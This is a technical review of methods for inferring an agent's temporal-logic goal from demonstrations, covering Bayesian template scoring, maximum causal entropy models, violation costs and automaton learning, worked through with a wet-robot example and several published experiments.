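A full likelihood would need a model of the environment and of how the agent chooses its actions. Shah and colleagues replace it with a score that depends only on the formula. If φ has N clauses, there are 2ᴺ possible patterns of true and false clauses, and only one of them has every clause true. Treating all patterns as equally likely gives the size-based likelihood of a successful demonstration α:

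P(α | φ) ∝ 2ᴺ if α satisfies φ, and ε otherwise.

An extra clause therefore doubles a formula's score on every demonstration that still satisfies the formula. The idea comes from Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts from examples. A narrow hypothesis that keeps fitting the data deserves more credit than a broad one that also fits, because the data are less likely to fit the narrow one by chance.

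The size-independent likelihood gives no such credit:

P(α | φ) = 1 − ε if α satisfies φ, and ε otherwise.

In this version, ε is a small probability. Suppose an investigator has added the drying rule as a candidate clause and starts with odds of 9 to 1 against it. The table shows how the clause's probability changes as demonstrations arrive, all of which satisfy the formula both with and without the clause.

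| Satisfying demonstrations | Size-based odds for the clause | Size-based probability | Size-independent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 : 9 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 : 9 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 : 9 | 47% | 10% |
| 4 | 16 : 9 | 64% | 10% |

Under the size-based rule, the formula with the extra clause becomes more probable than the one without it after four demonstrations. Under the size-independent rule it never does, because both formulas receive the same factor from each demonstration. The odds under this rule change only when a demonstration satisfies one formula and violates the other. Since adding a clause never makes a formula easier to satisfy, successful demonstrations alone can lower the odds of the longer formula under this rule but cannot raise them.

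Using a factor of 2 amounts to assuming that an agent acting at random would satisfy each clause half the time. Shah and colleagues make this connection by comparing their score with an earlier maximum-entropy likelihood from Vazquez-Chanlatte and others. If random behavior satisfied a clause with probability q, the matching factor would be 1/q. For a clause that random behavior satisfies 90% of the time, the factor would be only 1.11 per demonstration, and it would take 21 demonstrations to overcome the same prior odds.

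The score also treats clauses as independent when they are not. A complete order over five subtasks adds ten ordering clauses, so each demonstration that follows it multiplies its odds against an unordered specification by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But a random shuffle produces that order with probability 1/120, because "1 before 2" and "2 before 3" imply "1 before 3". Under the sets-of-chains prior, the unordered specification starts out about four times as probable as any one complete order. After a single demonstration, the order the demonstrator happened to use is about 250 times as probable as the unordered specification.

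A formula that correctly rejects a labeled failure scores 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1), because 2ᴺ − 1 of the 2ᴺ patterns violate at least one clause. This score is 2 for one clause but only about 1.001 for ten. A formula that wrongly accepts a failure receives the mismatch penalty. Failures therefore help mainly by eliminating formulas that are too permissive, which successes cannot do.

### Sampling the posterior

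Even with the template, there are too many formulas to score one by one. The table-setting task has one candidate "always" clause and eight subtasks, which give 512 combinations of "always" and "eventually" clauses. The eight subtasks can also form 394,353 sets of chains, so the template allows about 202 million formulas in total.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids scoring them all by taking a random walk that visits formulas in proportion to their posterior probability. From the current formula φ₁, the sampler proposes another formula φ₂ and moves to it with probability

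min(1, P(φ₂ | D) / P(φ₁ | D)),

where D is the set of demonstrations. Only the ratio matters, so the sampler never has to compute the sum over all formulas in Bayes' rule. In the example with four demonstrations, a sampler at the formula without the drying clause always accepts a proposal to add it. A sampler at the formula with the clause accepts a proposal to remove it with probability 9/16. If it proposes both moves equally often, it spends 64% of its time at the formula with the clause, in agreement with the table.

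Anyone reimplementing the method should check this acceptance rule. It is correct only when a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, but Shah and colleagues describe drawing proposals from the prior. In that case, the prior terms cancel and the ratio should contain only the likelihoods. Their implementation left such details to webppl, a programming language for probabilistic models. It drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100, which still depended on the starting point.

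### Simulated routes and a dinner table

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that moved around a plane, visiting waypoints and avoiding five threats. The threats moved to random positions for each demonstration, and the agent did not have to visit a waypoint that fell inside a threat's zone. In one scenario the agent had to visit four waypoints in a fixed order. In a second, only three of five waypoints had a fixed order, and in a third, none did. They scored each inferred formula by dividing the number of clauses it shared with the true formula by the number that appeared in either.

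In the fully ordered scenario, the size-based likelihood gave formulas closer to the true one, and its posterior concentrated on fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated. The size-independent likelihood continued to favor simple, uninformative formulas that fit everything. In the partly ordered scenario, the true formula was among the five most probable once there were ten demonstrations, and in the unordered scenario it was the most probable. A poster by Shah and colleagues reports a similarity above 90% with more than ten demonstrations. Inference took 10 minutes on average for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for fifty. A competing algorithm, TempLogIn, which tries all shorter formulas before longer ones, finished in 33 minutes when limited to three clauses but found none of the relevant rules. With five clauses, it was still running after 24 hours.

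With the forest prior, the sampler found more of the correct orders from a few demonstrations, but also more orders that were not in the true formula. Shah and colleagues attribute both effects to a bias toward long chains. But their published settings imply the opposite bias, as the figures of 0.8% and 21% show, so the cause may be the sampler or a difference between the settings they used and those they published.

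In the other test, six participants set a table with up to eight pieces while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. They gave 71 demonstrations across four table configurations. The true formula had 12 clauses: avoid the centerpiece, place each of the eight pieces if the configuration calls for it, and put down the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order (three ordering clauses). With sets of chains as the prior, the true formula was always among the top five. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra clause, that the fork must go down before the spoon. Four demonstrations had broken this rule.

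That error hardly affects the similarity score, since a formula with the 12 true clauses and one false one scores 12/13, or 92%. Shah and colleagues also argue that extra ordering constraints do no harm, because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. That is reasonable for programming a robot, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know the agent's goal, because "fork before spoon" is not part of that goal.

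One reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the 2018 paper, called the experiments far too simple to show the method's value. Another objected that the paper reported only a single run, and asked how the method would behave when actions have random outcomes, as they do for the wet robot.

### Why the fork rule survived

Whether four violations should eliminate a rule depends on the penalty ε. Shah and colleagues set it to

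ε = 4 × ln 2 × (|T| + |Ω| + ½|Ω|(|Ω| − 1)),

where |T| is the number of candidate "always" clauses and |Ω| the number of subtasks. They intended one violation to cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations. For the table, the bracket is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, the largest number of clauses a formula could have, and ε is about 102.6. This is clearly not a probability, and there are two ways to read it.

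The first is to put 102.6 directly into the size-based likelihood. Assume that all 71 demonstrations satisfied the true formula, which then scores 2¹² = 4,096 on each. The formula with the fork rule scores twice as much on 67 demonstrations and 102.6, about a fortieth as much, on the other four. Overall,

2⁶⁷ × (102.6 / 4,096)⁴ ≈ 2⁴⁶,

so the fork rule wins by tens of trillions to one. This reading explains why it survived, but it makes little sense as a scoring rule. A formula with six clauses scores 64 on a demonstration that satisfies it and 102.6 on one that does not, so it would do better by being wrong.

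The second reading treats ε as a penalty on the logarithm of the likelihood, so a violation scores e^(−102.6), or 2⁻¹⁴⁸. This fits the stated intention better, because four demonstrations can contribute at most 4 × 37 = 148 doublings. Each violation then puts the fork rule 148 + 12 = 160 doublings behind the true formula, and the four together put it 640 behind. The 67 demonstrations that satisfy the rule recover only 67 doublings, so under this reading the sampler should have rejected the rule decisively.

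The published penalty therefore explains the fork rule only on the first reading. On that reading, however, the fork rule should also have won under the sets-of-chains prior, because adding it lowers a formula's prior probability by a factor of only 2.6, far too little to offset 2⁴⁶. The true formula should then have been far too improbable to appear among the top five. Neither reading accounts for both results. The sampler may not have converged, since it drew only 10,000 samples from a space of 202 million formulas, or the code may have used a different penalty.

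The stated intention would keep the rule if it applied to each clause separately, because four violations would cancel 16 of the 67 doublings and leave 51. But any ordering that more than four in five demonstrations happen to follow would eventually be inferred as a requirement. Some of the 67 demonstrations may also provide no evidence about the rule, because the clause counts as satisfied when the configuration calls for no fork.

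### Air-combat exercises

Shah and colleagues also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had met three objectives: gain air superiority, destroy a target in a set time window, and lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. Nobody had written down a true formula, so Shah and colleagues tested whether the inferred formula could predict the expert's verdict on exercises it had not seen. They compared its predictions with those of recurrent networks and a transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. The F1 score in the table combines the rates of missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.

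| Method and measure | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on successes and failures, F1 score* | | | |
| Recurrent networks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Inferred formula (sets of chains) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| *Trained on successes only, share of failures detected* | | | |
| Transformer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inferred formula (sets of chains) | 63% | 100% | 63% |

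When trained on both successes and failures, the transformer did better than the formulas on two of the three objectives, although the paper concludes that the formulas matched the expert better than supervised learning did. The formulas had a clear advantage when only successes were available. The transformer then classified every mission as a success, while the size-based score still favored formulas strict enough to reject some missions. With only 24 exercises, changing a single verdict can noticeably shift any of these figures.

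The formulas are readable, so a reader who knows the objective can find and remove unnecessary clauses. The formula for limiting losses correctly required friendly losses to stay below 25%, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of enemy fighters, neither of which is part of the objective. Both usually happened in missions that kept losses low, and the score rewards any clause that the successes have in common. An investigator who doesn't know the agent's goal can't identify the unnecessary clauses this way.

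### Orders that the environment forces

A more serious objection is that the score ignores where the demonstrations took place. *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design* (Sobti, Shome and Kavraki, 2023) says the approach is missing "any consideration of the environment". Suppose the wet robot's only route to the charger crosses the drying tile. Every successful run then satisfies ¬*recharge* U *drying*, and ten runs multiply the odds for that clause by 1,024. A robot whose only goal was to recharge would have produced the same ten runs, so they should not have changed the odds.

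The drying rule has a similar problem because a run that never touches water satisfies it automatically. The four demonstrations that raised its probability from 10% to 64% could all have been runs without water contact, which provide little or no evidence for the rule. Correcting this requires a likelihood that compares the agent's behavior with what the agent would have done without the rule, and that requires modeling the environment.

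Sobti and colleagues kept the likelihood but changed the demonstrations. They recruited 20 people to steer a simulated robot to four colored diamonds while avoiding two obstacles. Four groups of five participants received different instructions about the order of the diamonds, from a complete order to none. Each participant gave ten demonstrations under each of three conditions, for a total of 600. In one condition the layout stayed the same, in another it changed at random, and in the third an algorithm designed it.

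The algorithm finds the orders that the current posterior supports most strongly and reverses as many as it can without contradiction. It then plans a short path through the obstacles and places the diamonds along it in the reversed order. Somebody with no preference about the order would follow the new sequence because it is shortest, so taking a longer route to keep the old order is evidence for that order. In one run the posterior favored red before blue, so the algorithm laid out a path through green, blue and red. The participant still visited red before blue.

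When the instructions specified a complete order, all three conditions worked well, because only one sequence was correct. When they specified no order, participants with a fixed layout took nearly the same route each time, and the method inferred an order that wasn't in the instructions. Random layouts reduced the error, and designed layouts reduced it further, reaching low error within ten demonstrations for every set of instructions. Varied routes also help explain the good results in the simulated scenario with no order. People who repeat the shortest route always visit a given pair of waypoints in the same order, but if an agent visits waypoints in random order, the chance that the pair's order is the same in all ten demonstrations is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%.

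### Asking a teacher about chosen executions

Another way to remove unnecessary clauses is to ask someone who knows the goal. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, start from a few demonstrations and then have the robot perform the task in ways that may or may not be acceptable. A teacher accepts or rejects each execution, which provides a new labeled example.

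The robot chooses the execution whose acceptance probability is closest to one half. An execution's acceptance probability is the total posterior probability of the formulas it satisfies. In the paper's example, a robot has two candidate formulas for setting a table. Both require the bowl and forbid the fork. The first, with probability 0.3, also requires the plate to be placed before the bowl, while the second, with probability 0.7, does not. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, and placing the fork violates both, so the robot can already predict the teacher's answer in either case. Placing only the bowl satisfies just the second formula, so its acceptance probability is 0.7 and the teacher's answer would distinguish the two formulas. For the wet robot after the four demonstrations above, the useful test is to drive through water and straight to the charger, which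 has acceptance probability 0.36, the combined probability of the formulas without the drying rule.

To produce such an execution, Shah and colleagues build a reward machine whose nodes record what each candidate formula still requires. The reward at the end of the task is the sum of the formulas' probabilities, each added if the execution satisfied the formula and subtracted if not. If the sum is R, the probability that the execution is acceptable is (1 + R)/2, so the best query ends at the node where R is closest to zero. The robot then learns a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching that node and −1 for entering a node from which it can no longer be reached.

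In simulations, Shah and colleagues compared this procedure with random executions and with additional demonstrations, keeping the total number of examples equal. They ran 200 trials for each number of queries from one to six. Chosen queries brought the posterior closest to the true formula, and their advantage grew with the number of examples. Additional demonstrations made the posterior about as concentrated as chosen queries did, but often around the wrong formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, near-identical demonstrations raised the probability of formulas with too many clauses, as would be expected from the size-based score.

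They then asked 27 people to teach a robot arm to set a table, using two demonstrations and three queries each. The arm made no mistakes in any of its final test executions, but the most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 people. An incorrect formula can produce correct behavior on every test, so a robot's success at the task is weak evidence that the inferred goal is correct. The procedure also depends on a teacher who knows the goal and judges every execution correctly. An investigator studying a trained agent usually has no such teacher and can only observe the agent in situations chosen to reveal its goal.

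## Scoring a specification by how an agent pursuing it would act

Without a teacher, an investigator has to judge candidate goals from the agent's actions, which can reveal a goal even if the agent never achieves it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia open their paper with an agent that tries to reach a charger without touching lava while a wind pushes it off course. It never succeeds, but anyone who sees which way it tried to move at each step can guess the task. A score based only on event labels, like the one in the previous section, counts this run as a violation of the correct goal. To count the run as evidence for that goal, the investigator needs the agent's actions, the probabilities of their outcomes, and a model of how an agent with that goal would act.

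### Comparing the agent with random behavior

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, built such a model from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the agent satisfies a specification φ with probability p. Many probability distributions over histories have that success rate, and the principle selects the one that is otherwise as random as possible:

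P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · e^(λφ(ξ)) / Z.

Here ξ is a complete history, including its actions, and w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The function φ(ξ) is 1 if the history satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the success rate to p, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Since φ(ξ) has only two values, all successful histories share one factor and all failures share another. Let q be the probability that random actions satisfy φ, and P₀(ξ) the probability that they produce ξ. The successes have total probability q under random actions and must have total probability p in the model, so their factor is p/q. The same argument gives the factor for failures:

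P(ξ | φ) = P₀(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ, and P₀(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise.

P₀(ξ) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. If a fraction p of N demonstrations satisfies φ, the logarithm of the remaining factors is

N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The expression in brackets measures how far the agent's success rate is from the random one. It is also large when the agent succeeds much less often than chance, so φ and its negation get the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by requiring p to be at least q.

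Unlike the template method, this score gives no credit for orderings that the environment forces. If every route to the charger crosses the drying tile, then the same histories satisfy "recharge" and "dry off, then recharge". Both specifications have the same q, so adding the clause doesn't improve the score. If the clause does exclude some histories and lowers q from 5% to 4%, each successful run multiplies the odds in favor of the longer specification by 5/4.

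In the experiment, a robot already had the goal of recharging while avoiding lava, and the search had to infer the drying rule from five demonstrations. The candidates were 930 formulas generated by a small grammar. Adding histories to a specification can never lower q, so among candidates that fit the same demonstrations, the narrowest scores best. The search can therefore skip the others, which saves time because computing q is the slow step. It computed q for 172 candidates, took about 95 seconds, and returned the drying rule, written with past-tense operators.

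Preferring narrow specifications risks overfitting. If the grammar had allowed it, a specification listing only the five demonstrated histories would have scored higher than the drying rule. The score also doesn't depend on how a run succeeded. A run over dry ground and a run with a detour to the drying tile multiply the odds for the drying rule by the same factor, though only the detour shows the robot responding to being wet.

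### Why this model is too optimistic about chance

The factor e^λ applies to entire histories, which include chance outcomes as well as the agent's choices. The model therefore makes both lucky outcomes and good decisions more probable.

Suppose the wet robot is at the junction with one choice left, and its only goal is to recharge without touching lava. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.95. The detour succeeds with probability 0.85, because its extra steps leave more room for slips. With λ = 10, the total weights of the two routes are

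direct: 0.95e¹⁰ + 0.05, and detour: 0.85e¹⁰ + 0.15.

The model robot takes the detour 47% of the time, so the extra risk of the direct route has little effect on its choice. Once it has chosen the direct route, its probability of failing is about 2 in a million instead of 5%, as if it were certain in advance not to slip.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that this makes the predicted agent overly optimistic. Such a model gives too little weight to the possibility that a robot will slip, so it does not predict that the robot will correct its path afterward. The model is sound when the outcomes of actions are certain, or when the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance and cannot react to what happens, but neither condition holds for the wet robot.

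### The maximum causal entropy model

The remedy is to randomize the agent's decisions while leaving chance alone. Causal entropy measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened so far:

H = E[−Σₜ ln π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)].

The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* credits both the original principle and its causal version to Ziebart and colleagues, who used them to infer ordinary rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia adapted the causal version to specifications. They select the policy with the highest causal entropy among all history policies that satisfy φ with probability p.

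Three equations, known as the soft Bellman equations, define this policy. For a history h and an action a,

Q(h, a) = E[V(h followed by a and s′)], averaged over the next state s′;

V(h) = θ · φ(h) if h is complete, and ln Σₐ e^Q(h, a) otherwise;

π(a | h) = e^(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

The computation starts at the end of the episode, where a history is worth θ if it satisfies the specification and 0 if not. This terminal reward is the only reward. Working backward, the equations take an ordinary average over chance outcomes and a "soft maximum", the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, over the agent's choices. Replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary maximum would give the standard equations for an optimal agent. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two operations, but its equations have them the right way round.)

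The soft maximum of n equal values v is v + ln n, so a position has a higher value when more actions from it lead to success. The model robot therefore prefers positions with several good actions to positions with fewer, even if both offer the same chance of success under perfect play.

The number θ is the rationality coefficient. At θ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as θ grows it approaches an optimal agent. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show that replacing the values 1 for success and 0 for failure with nearly any other pair leads to the same policy, because θ adjusts until the success rate is p.

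### One decision at the junction

Return to the wet robot's choice, with θ = 10. If its goal lacks the drying rule, the values of the two routes are

Q(direct) = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, and Q(detour) = 10 × 0.85 = 8.5.

The detour has probability e^8.5 / (e^8.5 + e^9.5) = 0.27. If the goal includes the drying rule, the direct route always fails, so its value is 0. The detour's value is still 8.5, so its probability rises to 0.9998. Each detour taken while wet therefore favors the rule by 0.9998/0.27, or about 3.7 to 1.

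A prior that favors simple goals counts against the drying rule. Suppose the penalty is 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms of probability), or prior odds of about 148 to 1 against the rule. Each detour adds ln 3.7 = 1.31 nats of evidence for the rule. Three detours add 3.9 nats, which is too little to offset the penalty. Four add 5.25 nats and bring the rule's probability to 56%.

In a later paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the same calculation in terms of surprise, the negative logarithm of a demonstration's probability. The detour has a surprise of 1.31 nats under the plain goal and almost none under the goal with the drying rule. The best goal minimizes the total surprise plus the penalty for complexity.

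### How the rationality coefficient changes the evidence

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on θ. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| θ | Success rate, plain goal | Detour probability, plain goal | Detour probability, drying rule | Odds for the rule per detour | Detours needed to overcome 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 50% | 50% | 1 | never |
| 2 | 90.5% | 45% | 85% | 1.9 | 8 |
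| 5 | 91.2% | 38% | 99% | 2.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 92.3% | 27% | over 99.9% | 3.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 93.8% | 12% | over 99.9% | 8.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 94.9% | 0.7% | over 99.9% | 149 | 1 |

An investigator sets θ separately for each candidate specification, based on a required success rate p. The success rate rises with θ, so a binary search can find the value that gives p. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest estimating p from the share of demonstrations that satisfy the candidate when there are many demonstrations, and choosing p by hand when there are few.

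The second column shows how sensitive θ can be to the assumed success rate. Raising the rate from 92.3% to 94.9% raises θ from 10 to 50, and one detour then counts as much as four did before. Dozens of runs could not reliably distinguish these two rates. If every demonstration succeeds, the observed rate is 100%, which no value of θ can produce when a slip can ruin any plan. Using the same p for every candidate is also a problem, because some candidates may be unable to reach it. In this example, no robot can satisfy the drying rule more than 85% of the time, so a common rate of 92% is impossible under that rule.

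The model assumes that the agent knows the environment's probabilities, plans with them correctly, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent that took the detour because it misjudged the distances would look like an agent with the drying rule. Telling incompetence from a different goal requires other checks.

### Keeping the calculation small

Solving the soft Bellman equations directly requires computing a value for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the episode's length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid listing the histories by turning the episode into a yes-or-no function of a string of bits.

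On the robot's grid, two bits encode the choice among four actions. Five fair coin flips encode the slip, since all five come up heads with probability 1/32. A ten-step episode therefore takes 70 bits, and the function returns 1 if the resulting history satisfies the specification. A binary decision diagram represents this function as a branching chart that tests the bits in order of time. Two rules shrink it:

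- If two branches lead to identical continuations, the diagram merges them. Two histories that reach the same tile at the same time, both wet, share everything that follows.
- If a bit makes no difference, the diagram skips it. After the robot touches lava, for example, no later bit matters.

Each skipped action bit adds ln 2 to the value, because the soft maximum of two equal values v is v + ln 2. Skipped coin flips need no correction, because the average of two equal values is the same value. To score a demonstration, the program must also find coin flips that would have produced each observed move, which is usually easy.

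If an episode has τ steps, k coin flips encode chance at each step, and a DFA with |U| nodes can check the specification, the size of the diagram is at most

τ · (log₂|A| + k) · 2ᵏ · |A| · |S| · |U|.

This bound grows linearly with the episode length τ, not exponentially. It is loose, though. For a 64-tile grid, ten steps and four nodes, it gives about 2.3 million, while the actual diagram for the robot's full goal had 577 nodes.

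As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge, someone who already has the DFA can get linear instead of exponential growth without the diagram, by combining the DFA with the position and the time and solving the same equations on the result. For this grid that takes 2,560 entries per DFA node, or 10,240 for four nodes. The diagram is smaller still, and building it finds the shared continuations automatically, so nobody has to work out the smallest DFA first.

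### What the experiments found

The main experiment used the six unlabeled demonstrations described at the start, one of which fails. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored eight candidate specifications and set each one's θ to match the share of demonstrations that satisfied it. The scores are log-likelihoods in nats relative to random actions.

| Specification | Score | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|
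| No requirement (random actions) | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| Drying rule | −10 | 850 |
| Avoid lava, recharge | 4 | 523 |
| Avoid lava, drying rule | −2 | 1,913 |
| Recharge, drying rule | 15 | 1,842 |
| All three | 27 | 577 |

The diagram for the drying rule has 750 nodes, according to Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's slides. Each diagram took two seconds or less to build. The true goal scored highest, despite the failed run. Adding the drying rule to the other two requirements raised the score by 23 nats, a factor of about ten billion, so only an extreme prior could have reversed the result.

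A specification's score is not the sum of its clauses' scores. The three requirements score −22, 5 and −10 individually, a total of −27, but +27 together. A robot whose only goal was to avoid lava would have little reason to go near the charger, so the demonstrations are very unlikely under that goal alone. An investigator who discarded every clause that scored below random would have lost two of the three correct ones.

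A second experiment tested the case of the agent blown off course, using a 15-step episode, a single failed demonstration and an assumed success rate of 0.9. The causal model made the demonstration more than three times as likely under the true goal as under "avoid lava", "recharge" or random actions. The earlier model gave relative log-likelihoods of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true goal, so the true goal came last and all three scored below random actions. In the earlier model's formula, a failed run contributes (1 − p)/(1 − q) whatever the agent tried to do. This is less than 1 whenever the agent is better than random, so a failure can't support the goal the agent was pursuing.

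These tests are small, and the researchers chose the candidates by hand and put no prior over them. They show that the score can be used to pick the right goal from a short list. Producing the list is a separate problem, which is harder when the candidates are automata of unknown size.

### Counting violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measured how badly a run breaks a formula instead of only whether it does. Their violation cost is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted for the run to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. If the robot crosses one water tile and then recharges while wet, deleting the water step makes the run satisfy the formula, so the violation cost is about 1. If it crosses three water tiles first, the violation cost is about 3.

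A formula's score is the cost of the observed behavior minus the expected cost of random behavior, and lower is better. Subtracting the random cost keeps formulas that any behavior would satisfy from scoring well. A second objective is to use fewer symbols in the formula. The search keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both objectives.

The score has two versions, one based on the states the agent visited and the other on the agent's choices. The second version calculates the expected violations of a policy that picks at random among the actions observed in each situation. Kasenberg and Scheutz compared the two in a world with a good state and a bad state, where trying to reach the good state works 1% of the time. The agent's goal was to always be in the good state, and it tried at every step. In three ten-step demonstrations, it got there once.

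With the state-based score, the correct formula tied with "always false", which no behavior can satisfy. The search kept the correct formula in only 2 of 20 runs with this score, but in all 20 with the action-based score. As with the agent in the wind, the agent's attempted actions provided the evidence. Some runs also kept "at every step, the good state holds now or next", which had a better action-based score than the correct formula (−0.94 against −0.46, where lower is better). The correct formula stayed on the list only because of the preference for short formulas.

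The other test used a vacuum robot with 77 states and five actions, whose specified formula was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned this formula. It returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again". Both are shorter, and the second also scored better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that "always clean" describes the robot better than its actual formula because it is simpler and produces identical behavior. They also note that ordinary rewards can express the goals in both tests, so neither test shows that the method can detect goals that depend on memory.

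A search with the action-based score took about nine hours in the vacuum world for 50 generations of 100 formulas, or roughly seven seconds per formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia criticize this running time and point out that the score is not a likelihood, so an investigator cannot combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule. However, the method needs no success rate or rationality coefficient. It assumes only that the agent knows its formula and breaks it less than a random agent would.

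### Assuming a nearly optimal agent

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, study machines that move through continuous space, such as robot arms. They assume that the agent minimizes some quantity, such as path length, while satisfying a formula. They also assume that every demonstration succeeds and that the motion is deterministic.

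Part of their method infers where the labeled regions are. At a minimum of a cost c under constraints gᵢ ≤ 0, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions hold:

∇c + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ = 0, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢgᵢ = 0.

A constraint can have a nonzero multiplier λᵢ only where the path touches its boundary. Minimizing the cost alone would straighten a bend in open space, so a path that bends there must touch the boundary of some unknown region. This inference assumes that the agent moves efficiently, but not that it chooses a good overall plan.

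Inferring the formula requires a further assumption, because an agent with a poor plan might visit regions for no reason. Chou and colleagues assume that each demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times the minimum. Any path that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then violate the true formula. Their algorithm proposes the shortest formula that fits, looks for a path that satisfies it at a cost below this threshold, and adds any such path as a negative example. Nobody has to demonstrate failures such as spilling a drink or crashing. They prove that the algorithm finds a shortest consistent formula if one exists in the grammar and the path planner always finds a path when there is one. The planner they used for complicated machines is not guaranteed to do so.

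In one test, two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality showed how a seven-joint arm should fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it without tilting it. With δ = 0.7, the algorithm found the correct formula on its third proposal, and each proposal took about 30 minutes. It left out an irrelevant region that both demonstrations crossed, because crossing it had taken no extra effort. In another test, a simulated drone inspected three regions around a building. The algorithm confused the building with one of the regions when given one demonstration, but found the correct formula when given two.

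In a third test, a robot had to fetch a mug, visit a coffee machine and go to a goal. One demonstration did not show that coffee had to come before the goal, because the shortest path visited them in that order anyway. A demonstration on a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to keep the order, showed that the order was required.

In the wet robot example, the inferred goal depends heavily on δ. Suppose a run with the detour takes ten steps and the direct route takes six. With δ = 0.5, any route under 10/1.5 = 6.7 steps must violate the goal. The direct route satisfies the plain goal in six steps, so a single detour rules that goal out. With δ = 0.7, the threshold drops to 5.9 steps, which is below six, so no number of identical detours rules out the plain goal. The causal entropy model would treat each repeated detour as further evidence, and it would also allow for the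 possibility that the robot took a long route because it slipped.

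## Searching over automata when the needed memory is unknown

An investigator who doesn't know what the agent remembers can't list every candidate goal to score, but can search over all deterministic finite automata (DFAs) up to some size. An automaton's nodes are its memory, so the search determines both what to remember and what counts as success. However, there are far too many automata to score one at a time.

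### How many automata there are

The transition table of an automaton with n nodes and k event labels has nk entries, and each entry can be any of the n nodes. Any subset of the nodes can be accepting. With the starting node fixed, there are

n^(nk) · 2ⁿ

automata. The table gives the numbers for the wet robot's four labels. The last column assumes two seconds per candidate, the longest that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia needed to build a decision diagram for one specification.

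| Nodes | Automata | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 34 minutes |
| 3 | 4,251,528 | 98 days |
| 4 | 68,719,476,736 | about 4,400 years |

The robot's full goal needs four nodes. Many of the automata differ only in how their nodes are named, but removing these duplicates still leaves too many to score. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) gives a lower bound of 2ⁿ · n^((k−1)n) on the number of minimal automata with n nodes that accept different sets of sequences, for n of at least 3. For four nodes the bound is about 268 million automata, which would take 17 years to score.

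### Learning from labeled examples

Computer scientists have long studied an easier problem, in which each example sequence is labeled as a success or a failure. The task is to find the smallest DFA that accepts all the successes and rejects all the failures.

Suppose "recharge" and "water, drying, recharge" are successes and "water, recharge" is a failure. A learner first arranges the examples in a tree, with one node for every beginning of a sequence, and then merges nodes to get a small automaton. The start and the node after "water" can't merge, because recharging leads to a success from the first and a failure from the second. Two nodes are enough for these three examples. One two-node automaton accepts whenever the robot is dry, even if it never recharges. If the investigator adds the empty sequence and "water" as failures, the learner needs three nodes, for example "dry", "wet" and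 "recharged". This automaton still has no rule about lava, because no example includes lava.

Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues present merging as a coloring problem in *Learning DFA Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*. Tree nodes with the same color become one automaton node. A learner can give this problem to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. One variable represents whether tree node v has color i, and another whether color i is accepting. Successes must have accepting colors, failures must have rejecting colors, and two nodes of the same color must lead to the same color on the same label. The learner finds the minimum number of colors by trying one, then two, and so on until the conditions can be satisfied.

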